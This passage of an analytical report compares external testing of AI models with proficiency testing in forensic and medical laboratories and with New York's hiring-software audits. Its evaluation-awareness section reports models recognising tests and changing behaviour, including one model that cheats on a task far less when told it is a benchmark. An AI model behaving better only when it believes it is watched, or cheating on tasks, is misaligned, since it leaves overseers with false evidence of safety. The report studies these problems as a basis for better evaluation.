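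Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, which cannot choose its regulator, Anthropic chose METR. Experts have raised this as a concern about the independence of evaluators at both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR also depends on AI companies for some resources. It says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided model access and tokens (an allowance of free use) for its research.

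METR has published findings that its host, Anthropic, might have preferred to avoid. It estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development about 1.9 times, and possibly up to three times. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace, and the company said in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that internal use of the model did not reach it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could not be confident of this given METR's range. METR's figure was for a more advanced internal model, so it does not directly contradict the card. But the day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

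### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to his company too. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish what it finds.

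The assessors will be able to see some of the material that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo's access, which is the best documented, covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

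Apollo's six researchers can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both the criticism and the reply.

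These limits matter because staff often know about problems that nobody has written down. An assessor who sees only the agreed data can check the claims OpenAI chose for examination, but is less likely to hear about a problem that nobody thought to include.

Apollo will publish two reports, each with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence that supports a conclusion, and Apollo can explain how the deletions affect what readers can judge. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, another post on thezvi, quotes a stricter rule for conversations with employees. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI therefore has no general veto over Apollo's conclusions, but it can keep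 some of the evidence for them from the public.

The table compares Apollo's terms with those of the two evaluators at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | A narrow review of one chapter of a risk report | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Needs approval to publish | No | Yes | No, except for some information from staff |
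| What the company can keep out | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | The whole review | Confidential information, including evidence |

Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI programme and its choice of assessors, but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. Judging by the published terms, he is right, because Apollo's team at OpenAI does not have the access, close to an employee's, that METR's team has at Anthropic.

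### Government testers and the missing companies

Governments also test models with the developers' consent. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, as did METR and Frontier Design. Wang and colleagues gave credit only to OpenAI and Anthropic for sharing non-public information with the US government. Both had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. The other 14 companies had joined a consortium that the institute runs, but the researchers found no evidence that any of them used it to share such information.

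It is harder to find out what government testers may publish, or whether a company can stop them. Brundage and colleagues point out that the public rarely sees the terms on which developers grant this kind of access. Outsiders may learn that a government institute tested a model without knowing how long the institute had, what it was allowed to examine or whether it found anything it could not report.

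A newer agreement covers more companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House accord on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI says its four assessors are part of how it is meeting that commitment. So far, only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have embedded evaluators in this way. The other four signatories could meet the commitment with much narrower arrangements.

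Google and Meta have at least worked with METR, which piloted risk assessments with them and three other companies. xAI was not part of that pilot, but it has signed the accord. DeepSeek and Mistral, whose models also appear in the Index tables, took part in neither. They may have given other evaluators access without announcing it, or no outsider may have asked them.

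## Why do AI developers and buyers pass over published test sets?

AI developers report few results on shared safety tests, and many of the companies that buy access to their models do not rely on published scores when deciding what to launch. Buyers have little reason to fear a poor score, since it embarrasses the developer rather than them, and running a public benchmark usually takes little more than some computing and staff time. Buyers who still ignore a test probably don't expect to learn much from it.

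### Interviews with builders and users

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people, four in industry and one at a university, who had built AI safety benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. They wanted safety benchmarks to measure progress and allow comparisons between companies, but they were often unsure whether anyone used the ones they had made. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but still did not know if any developer had adopted it.

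The builders did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations either. Those in industry relied on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), user logs and user feedback. Only one of the five builders regularly updated a published benchmark. Another had planned to, but lost the incentive after hearing nothing about whether people were using it. Low uptake can therefore leave a test out of date, which gives other companies more reason to ignore it.

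Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks or decided against them (*More than Marketing*, 2024). Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All used benchmarks to compare models, but they disagreed about what a better score proved.

A better score was often enough for researchers. One team leader said that a paper whose method does not beat the benchmark will not get published. Product staff used scores mainly to catch mistakes, such as a new version doing worse than the old one. A software developer in this group had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark. Policy staff wanted to know whether a model was capable of something dangerous, and they could not learn this from a score showing that it beat last year's model.

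Bad scores influenced decisions more than good ones in all three groups. A very poor result could end a project, but a good one did not guarantee a launch. Product teams therefore do use benchmarks, but mostly to rule models out. Hardy and colleagues also tagged passages in the transcripts by the effect a score had. Ten described a decision based directly on a score, 14 described a decision that a score influenced, and two described a score that made no difference. These are counts of passages, not people, and they combine all three groups.

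Samples this small can show that a reason exists, but not how common it is. Even a random sample of five benchmark builders would have about a one-in-twenty chance of missing a reason shared by 45% of them. These samples were not random, because both teams recruited through professional contacts and social media. Hardy and colleagues also found few people who had decided against benchmarks, the group that matters most here. Neither study names its interviewees' employers, so readers cannot tell whether any of them help decide what a leading developer publishes.

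A larger study of Microsoft had similar findings. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study's 26 interviews and 332 survey replies from teams adding language models to software. The teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, and 46.5% reported choosing their measures ad hoc. This suggests that a preference for checking by hand is common, at least in one well-resourced company.

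### No agreed consequence

One of the builders told Li and colleagues that nobody has settled what should follow from a good or bad score on a safety benchmark, except that a company can call its product okay. He thought companies often publicised such tests as part of a PR campaign. A venture capitalist interviewed by Hardy and colleagues compared public benchmarks in general to propaganda.

Suppose a developer's model refuses 88% of the harmful requests in a public test, while a rival's refuses 91%. The test has no pass mark, so the developer cannot tell whether 88% is good enough. Publishing the score would make it look slightly worse than its rival, and nothing happens if it doesn't publish. A forensic laboratory accredited by ANAB, by contrast, must report unexpected answers.

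The benchmark's builder is only partly responsible for this problem. A builder can suggest a pass mark, but only a customer, a regulator or the developer itself can decide what happens to a model that misses it. Until one of them does, a developer can publish only flattering scores without breaking any rule.

Setting a pass mark is also harder for safety than for mathematics, because experts disagree about the right answers. The builder of the mental health benchmark needed repeated training sessions and several rounds of marking before his clinicians agreed well enough on what counted as harm. Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks in which 94% disclosed some uncertainty about how to label their items. Another builder thought disagreement was natural because stereotypes differ around the world, and wanted benchmarks to include the range of opinion instead of forcing a single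 answer. Such a test might be fairer, but a company would find it even harder to tell whether its model had passed.

### Poor fit to the product

A benchmark usually tests a model by itself, but a customer uses a product that combines the model with instructions, a search system and an interface. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who built products, mostly on models they had not trained. One product turned conversations between doctors and patients into medical notes, where a small mistake could reverse a diagnosis. A high score on a general knowledge test would not show how often the product made such mistakes.

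Many teams also struggled to act on the results of their own tests. When the product gave a bad answer, they could not tell whether the cause was the model, the instructions or the documents the search system had found. A test of the model alone would have been even less help in finding the cause.

Some companies use no benchmarks at all. A chief technology officer told Hardy and colleagues that no benchmark covered the kinds of data his customers cared about. His company did not build its own because the improvements it wanted were too subtle for an automatic score. It judged the model's work by hand instead. Another interviewee, who worked on safety features, could not use public tests because his employer had its own definition of safe behaviour.

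These people did not object to testing itself. Speech recognition developers were satisfied with their benchmarks, which measure how often the software gets a word wrong, something very close to what a customer wants to know. Many of the others built private tests that resembled their own products more closely, which they would be unlikely to do if they only wanted to avoid bad news.

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo explains the disagreement between researchers and product staff by separating two uses of a score. As a compass, it shows whether a model is getting better. As a certificate, it shows that a model is ready for use, which requires much stronger evidence. A researcher misled by a compass wastes some training time, but a false certificate can harm users who had no say in the test. Koyejo also co-wrote the 19-participant interview study, so his essay is an interpretation of its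 findings, not independent support for them.

Poor fit is a fault in the test, or at least in using it for that product, so a hospital supplier has good reason to ignore a general benchmark. Poor fit is a weaker excuse for developers. They report few scores on shared safety tests but many capability scores, which are just as remote from any particular product and which they would also leave out if fit were their main concern.

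### Leaked answers and bunched scores

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and one model would get 60% of them right without training on the answers. If its training data includes the answers to 30 randomly chosen questions, it gets those 30 right and 42 of the other 70, for a score of 72. A second model, trained on none of the answers, scores 65 and ranks below the first even though it is the stronger model.

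One of the builders interviewed by Li and colleagues believed that a question is valid only until its author shares it. He estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published and regarded building benchmarks as a recurring cost. An engineer in the Hardy study dealt with the problem by keeping his company's test data private and checking that the model suppliers would not keep it or train on it. This protects the test, but outsiders can't check the questions or the score. They also can't tell why the test is private, because a company with an embarrassing result would want to keep its test private too.

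Leaks do not make every public score useless. Koyejo describes a 2019 experiment in which researchers collected new photographs for ImageNet, a widely used image-recognition test. Systems were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, but those that had ranked highest on the old ones still ranked highest. A buyer who only wanted the best system would have chosen well from the old scores. Koyejo warns that this result does not cover leaked answers, or developers who train their models for the test more than others.

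Scores can also bunch at the top, which researchers call saturation. If one model gets 194 out of 200 questions right and another gets 196, the difference could easily be luck. If the answer key has four mistakes, even a perfect model would score only 196. Koyejo cites a 2026 study that found close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models. In November 2026 Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that Mythos 5.2 had essentially saturated ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

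Like an easy firearms kit, a saturated test can identify only very bad models, so a developer that stops reporting its results leaves out little information. Saturation would not explain why a developer left out a test when scores still varied widely.

### Models that recognise a test

A newer problem is that models can often detect tests and may then behave differently. Anthropic found that remarks about possibly being tested appeared more often in the output of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in that of any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security, the company thinks this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

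Counting the times a model says it suspects a test misses many cases, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* gives figures from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so someone who counted only disclosures would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

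Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models recognise tests by asking them directly. Twelve models read 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models doing real work, and answered yes-or-no questions about whether each was a test. For a randomly chosen pair of one test and one piece of real work, the models gave the test the higher suspicion score between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The experiment did not measure how often models consider whether they are being tested when nobody asks.

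It is harder to establish whether a suspicion of being tested changes what the model does. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and an automated judge then decides whether awareness of a test shaped one of the model's choices. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the results from the system card. The judge found such an effect in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the changes were, or whether they made the model behave better or worse. A model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation is real.

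*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), also on LessWrong, reports a small experiment that gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The experiment also measured the effect of telling a model about a test, which may differ from the effect of the model's own suspicion. Even so, a customer who saw only the 7% would badly underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats on the same task without that line.

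The problem extends beyond the leading companies' products. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) replicated test recognition in 37 open models. It argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

Test recognition is a genuine weakness of artificial tests. But it affects private tests too, as the figures from Anthropic's own audits show, so it does not justify replacing a public benchmark with a similar one built in-house. It is a better reason to study records of real use, which the industry builders already relied on. However, a company cannot collect those records from customers until it has released the model.

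### Amazon and NIST's face recognition test

Interviewees gave general reasons for passing over tests, but Amazon publicly gave a specific one. It had not submitted Rekognition, its cloud service for analysing and matching faces, to NIST's free test of face recognition software, and it explained why when critics questioned the service's accuracy.

Outsiders had tested Rekognition without needing Amazon's permission. In 2017 the analytics firm Novetta found that it correctly identified about 90% of people in relatively small databases, according to Biometric Update. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published a more critical test. Amazon responded with a similar test that used a stricter threshold for declaring a match and more than 30 times as many faces. It reported that Rekognition had misidentified no members of Congress. Biometric Update reported that Matt Wood, a senior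 manager at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also cited NIST research in defence of face recognition and said that the technology in that research was far behind Rekognition. Amazon could have used NIST's free test to check that claim.

In January 2019 researchers at MIT reported that Rekognition had mistaken darker-skinned women for men 31% of the time, compared with 1.5% for Microsoft's product, according to VentureBeat. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Wood objected that the researchers had used an outdated version of Rekognition and had not stated their confidence threshold. He also pointed out that guessing someone's gender is a different task from matching a face. Amazon had tested gender classification on more than 12,000 images and found no significant difference in accuracy between six ethnic groups.

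Wood then explained why NIST's test did not suit Rekognition. His original wording, which Biometric Update quoted in part, described it as a test for a "simple computer vision" model. AWS revised the post on 1 February to reflect "the current state of testing with NIST". In the revised version, Wood wrote that Rekognition runs on many kinds of Amazon server and "can't be 'downloaded'" for testing elsewhere. He argued that testing its components separately would not reproduce what customers use. He added that Amazon would welcome working with NIST to improve the test.

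The technical obstacle was real, because NIST runs developers' software on its own machines and a service spread across Amazon's data centres does not fit that procedure. NIST could have sent its photographs to the service over the internet, but it withholds them from developers so that nobody can prepare for the test.

The obstacle does not fully explain Amazon's absence, because Microsoft also sold face recognition as a cloud service and still submitted software to NIST. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one round of the test covered 127 algorithms from 45 developers, and Microsoft's were among the best. Amazon could presumably have prepared a version of its matching software for NIST too. The score would not have described the whole service, as Wood argued, but customers could still have compared Amazon's software with other companies' on the same photographs.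 Amazon's statements do not show whether it avoided the test because of the work involved, fear of the result or a sincere belief that the score would mislead people.

Amazon later accepted a different outside test. In October 2023 the accredited laboratory iBeta (2023) confirmed that it had tested Rekognition's Face Liveness feature together with its cloud component. The feature is meant to detect someone holding up a photograph or wearing a mask, so the test did not measure how accurately Rekognition matches faces. It does show that an outside laboratory can test part of a cloud service when the company cooperates.

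At least one customer still wanted the NIST score, and asked on Amazon's help forum about plans for a NIST test because many of their company's contracts required one (*AWS Rekognition NIST*). The only reply cited FedRAMP, a US government security approval for cloud services, which does not cover accuracy. It is unclear whether Amazon has since submitted its matching software to NIST.

### Testing examiners and testing models

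AI benchmarks and forensic proficiency tests share some faults. Both can be too easy or unlike real work, and models and examiners can treat a declared test differently from an ordinary case. The two fields differ more in who controls the testing and what happens afterwards.

| | Crime laboratory | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing without consent | Not possible | Possible once the model is on sale |
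| Record of a private attempt | The provider knows who ordered a kit and who replied | None, if the developer downloads a public benchmark |
| Test material | Usually new samples in each round | Often the same questions for years |
| After a bad result | The accreditation body may investigate and defence lawyers may ask about it | No fixed consequence |

A developer's refusal to take an external test does much less damage than a laboratory's, because outsiders can test a released model themselves. The researcher who ran the cheating experiment tested Fable 5.2 on a whole benchmark when it came out. If nobody knows how a released model does on a public safety test, outside researchers share the responsibility with the developer.

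Before release, a developer has as much control over outside testing as a laboratory director. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 only because Anthropic provided it, and Mowshowitz reports on thezvi that this version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. An outsider who waited for the public version would have tested a weaker model. The comparison with forensic laboratories is therefore closest for unreleased models and for the procedures a company uses to train and monitor them.

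Because developers can test in private, a missing benchmark score is harder to interpret than a laboratory's missing certificate. A developer can run a public benchmark overnight and delete a score it dislikes without anyone outside knowing. But popular benchmarks cost so little to run that customers could reasonably assume a large developer has tried them. If customers assumed this, a missing score would look more suspicious than a missing certificate, and developers would be under more pressure to publish. Many safety test scores were missing in late 2025, which suggests that customers were not yet applying much of that pressure.

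A bad result also counts against a person for longer than against a model. A defence lawyer can ask an examiner about a failed test years later, whereas a developer can release a new version within months and call the old result out of date, as Amazon did in 2019. Fear of a permanent record may deter crime laboratories from optional tests, but it is a weaker explanation for why AI developers pass over them.

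Blind testing is hard for Houston because mock cases take a lot of work to make, though its analysts recognise few of them. AI testers can produce thousands of artificial tasks with little effort, but the leading models recognise many of them. AI testers could learn from correct guesses, as Houston does. They could have models try to tell test records from real ones, then rewrite the tests that are easiest to spot.

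## What makes organisations take up tests?

Accreditation helps to explain why nearly all US crime laboratories use declared tests but few use blind ones. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, makes proficiency testing a condition of accreditation where a suitable scheme exists, and a laboratory can meet the condition with declared tests alone. According to the National Commission on Forensic Science's *Recommendation to the Attorney General Proficiency Testing* (2016), every accredited forensic provider must take proficiency tests. Official bodies have recommended blind tests but have not required them.

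This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the requirement, because blind tests are also harder to obtain. Figures from before and after a requirement are better evidence.

### Doctors' laboratories in the United States

Congress passed CLIA, the law that governs US medical laboratories, in 1988. Earlier federal rules had left out most of the small laboratories in doctors' offices. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 1996) reported in *Clinical Laboratory Performance on Proficiency Testing Samples* that 154,721 laboratories had registered by August 1995, of which only 11% had been under federal rules before CLIA. The final rules came out in 1992 and gave laboratories until 1 January 1994 to join an approved proficiency testing programme for a list of common tests, such as glucose.

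The programmes send out samples three times a year. Under *Subpart H--Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories*, a laboratory that does not participate successfully can lose its certificate or its Medicare payments. It must then do well in two rounds in a row before regulators will consider reinstating it.

St John, Lipman and colleagues (2000), in *Improvement in physician's office laboratory practices, 1989-1994*, used national random samples of office-based doctors and found that enrolment in proficiency testing rose from 32.4% in the 1989 and 1991 surveys to 52.7% in the 1993 and 1994 surveys. The first figure is a rare estimate of uptake when most doctors could refuse. Bom and Thran (1998), in *The Influence of CLIA ’88 on Physician Office Laboratories*, report a similar rate from a separate survey, in which 36% of practices had done proficiency testing in 1991. The rate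 was 69% in groups with several specialties and 31% among doctors who practised alone.

Enrolment may have stopped at about half because the 1993 survey came before the deadline, and because laboratories that do only waived tests are exempt. CMS's *CLIA Laboratories by CLIA Certificate Type (Non-Exempt Only)* (2023) shows that 80% of the laboratories it covers held waiver certificates in May 2023.

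Doctors could also avoid the new duties by giving up laboratory work. Bom and Thran analysed replies from 797 practices that had run moderately or highly complex tests in 1991. By 1995, 55% had dropped some of their tests because of CLIA and another 9% had dropped all of them. Closures can raise the uptake rate even if no more laboratories take proficiency tests. For example, if 324 of 1,000 office laboratories take proficiency tests and 94 of the others close, the rate rises from 32% to 36% (324 out of 906). That increase is less than a fifth of the rise that St John and colleagues found, so closures probably explain only a small part of it.

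Cutting back on testing also affected patients. Among doctors who had cut back, 78% reported delayed diagnoses, and 42% said the outside laboratory was more than 15 miles or 30 minutes away. These doctors had a reason to complain, and medical associations had sponsored the survey. CLIA also brought fees, inspections and staffing standards, so proficiency testing was only part of the burden. It may have been a small part, because practices that already took proficiency tests were not significantly less likely to stop offering some patient tests than similar practices that did not.

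The requirement also produced information that a voluntary scheme could not. In 1994 hospital and independent laboratories performed satisfactorily 97% of the time and doctors' offices 89%, so doctors' offices failed nearly four times as often. Before CLIA, results from regulated laboratories alone would have made American testing look better than it was. The CDC warns that its sample may not be representative, and that some newcomers may have failed because they had little experience of proficiency testing.

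### Digital forensics in England and Wales

The Forensic Science Regulator sets quality standards for criminal justice in England and Wales. The Regulator's codes called on organisations that examine phones and computers to gain accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, but at first the Regulator had no statutory power to enforce this. Tully, Cohen and colleagues report in *Quality Standards for Digital Forensics* that the number of organisations accredited for at least one digital activity rose from 30 in July 2018 to 47 in April 2019. The number of police forces among them rose from 21 to 33.

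The paper does not give the number of organisations that did digital forensic work, so these counts do not show what share were accredited. They also make accreditation look broader than it was. Of the 47 organisations, 43 held accreditation for copying the contents of computers, but only 19 for phones and 16 for analysing what was on a computer. A police force could be counted among the 47 even if its accreditation did not cover most of its digital work.

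In 61 initial assessments, UKAS, the accreditation body, found an average of 49 problems that the organisation had to fix. One examiner pressed the wrong key while copying a computer's drive and let the machine start up three times. Elsewhere, a laptop fell off a table and nobody recorded it. In 29 later visits to accredited units, the average was 20.

Tully and colleagues conclude that accreditation leads to measurable improvement. It probably does, but the fall from 49 to 20 exaggerates the improvement, because fourteen of the initial assessments ended with no offer of accreditation or a restricted one, while the later visits covered only units that had succeeded. Tully was the Regulator at the time and one of her co-authors worked for UKAS, so they were partly judging their own system.

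UKAS charged between £4,200 and £16,500 for an initial assessment. One organisation paid £8,700 more than another of similar size because it needed extra visits and checks. More than half of the assessments needed an extra visit, and accreditation took 19 months on average. Organisations also had to pay their own staff to check methods and write procedures, but Tully and colleagues had no reliable estimate of that cost. One critic they cite called the burden of validating methods "near unmanageable". Tully and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have to share the work nationally or internationally.

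The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 later gave the Regulator legal powers, and a statutory code took effect in October 2023. The Regulator can now investigate and issue compliance notices, and courts can take a breach of the code into account. The rise from 30 to 47 came before these changes, so it shows what an official expectation achieved without legal force.

### New York City's law on hiring software

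New York City started with a legal requirement, but let employers decide whether it applied to them. Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants and staff seeking promotion. An employer that uses such software must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

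A bias audit compares how often the software selects people of different races and sexes, without testing whether it picks good employees. If the software selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the software's score, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, and outsiders cannot see how much weight either gives the score.

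For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to candidates (3%). Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

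Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used software that the law covers, so the 5% is not a compliance rate. An employer with no audit online might have used no such software, decided that the law did not apply, or kept its audit private. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, much as some doctors gave up tests to avoid CLIA.

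There is also evidence that some employers hid their results. Auditors said some clients had paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to post the audit. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports did. Employers had a financial reason to withhold bad results, because the city's maximum fine is $547,500 a year, whereas a published low ratio could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

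In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in the law's first two years. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one problem, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. In one call, staff told the auditor to complain to the employer.

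Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies the city reviewed came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The review therefore left out employers that had posted nothing, so an employer that ignored the law was safer from this kind of check than one that tried to comply.

The department accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Without such a process, it was unlikely to find any. Enforcement may become stricter under a new commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, and that the department has warned companies about harmful uses of algorithms.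 The department's $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash in September 2026 concerned delivery workers' pay, not hiring software.

### Inducements

Organisations may also take tests because they get something in return. *Quality Management in forensic science* (Neuteboom, Ross and colleagues, 2023) asked managers of forensic laboratories why they had sought accreditation, which involves proficiency testing. Of 97 managers, 73% mentioned self-improvement, 57% legislation and 43% membership of an international network. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes requires its members to be accredited, while the other international networks do not. More than half of the managers worked in Europe, so membership may matter less elsewhere.

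Managers could give several reasons, and self-improvement is a flattering one, so the percentages do not show which reason led them to take the tests. The survey also did not compare laboratories inside a network with similar ones outside it. But managers did value the tests they took, with 47% naming proficiency testing among the things that brought the most improvement, compared with 4% for customer surveys.

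Neuteboom and colleagues conclude that police and courts, the laboratories' customers, had very little influence on accreditation. But in American health insurance, large employers demanded accreditation and many insurers obtained it. The difference could be that an employer can switch insurers, while a police force may have only one laboratory to use. Laboratories have a stronger reason to seek accreditation or take a test when their access to official databases depends on it. Some jurisdictions require accreditation before a laboratory can upload DNA profiles, and a similar rule in Brazil led many laboratories to join the free GITAD test.

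Most other inducements have only been proposed. In 2016 the National Commission on Forensic Science voted, with 97% in favour, to recommend that the US Justice Department offer grants and training to laboratories that take proficiency tests, and give those laboratories preference for federal casework. The commission gave no evidence that these measures would raise uptake.

Protection from legal use of the results is also untested. *Null Compliance* points out that no federal body has promised employers a "safe harbour" from liability based on an audit they publish. Connecticut's new law on employment software will offer weaker protection from October 2027. It allows evidence of anti-bias testing to count when someone brings a discrimination claim, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The law drew on New York's but requires only notices,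 not bias audits, so employers' response will show whether they test voluntarily when testing might help them in court.

The evidence that confidentiality or practical help increases uptake is weak. The Spanish scheme for errors before analysis is confidential, yet few laboratories take part, so confidentiality is not enough by itself. In the African HIV scheme, more laboratories returned results after the organisers offered technical help, but the help may not have been the reason.

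The table compares the approaches that have figures.

| Approach | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law with penalties | Proficiency testing in US doctors' laboratories | 32.4% | 52.7% |
| Official expectation | Accreditation for digital forensics in England and Wales | 30 organisations | 47 organisations |
| Law with wide discretion | Bias audits by New York employers | Not known | 18 of 391 published one |
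| No fee, with official recognition | GITAD's DNA test | 8 participants | 58 participants |
| Survey and feedback | Self-assessment by Belgian biobanks | About 3 of 11 | About 8 of 13 |
| Recommendation | Blind tests in US crime laboratories | About 10% | 10.6% |

None of these examples had a control group, so other changes could explain part of any rise. The American medical figures are the most reliable because they come from national random samples. GITAD and the Belgian biobanks had large increases without a general legal duty, but their organisers dealt with only a few dozen institutions, most of which they already knew. The same methods might achieve much less with thousands of institutions the organisers don't know.

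### Requirements for AI developers

The European Union has the most detailed rules on outside tests of AI models. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate the most powerful models, in addition to the companies' own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Each exception leaves the company some of the discretion that weakened New York's law, but it has to justify its choice to the EU's AI Office.

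OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the code binds all of them. A company that has not signed can show in some other way that it complies. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, but does not say that an outsider must do it. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

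California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires less. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by stating that none were involved. That would still help outsiders distinguish a developer that had no outside test from one that had a test and did not disclose it.

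The White House published a non-binding policy framework in March 2026, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026). A draft federal bill made public in June would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that "specifically regulate the development" of AI models. The bill could weaken or block state rules such as California's, depending on how courts read those words. The White House accord on independent evaluations, which six companies have signed, is voluntary.

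A law that only required developers to run today's public benchmarks would miss many of the dangers that worry regulators. Prandi and colleagues used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the EU code lists. On average across the benchmarks, 61.6% of the questions relevant to the code concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research without people. This is partly because most of the six benchmarks the researchers chose test general knowledge or reasoning. But developers commonly report tests of this kind, and they could easily satisfy a rule that required nothing else.

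### The case against compulsion

Compelling an organisation to complete a test doesn't ensure that anyone learns from the result. UKAS found that a digital forensics unit had received a proficiency test result in December 2017 and had not evaluated it by September 2018. Another accredited unit's programme called for more than 500 internal audits a year, which the assessors considered unsustainable for its staff. In New York, several employers posted the same report as other employers or their software vendor, so the 18 posted reports included only 13 different ones. None contained enough information to help a job applicant decide whether to apply.

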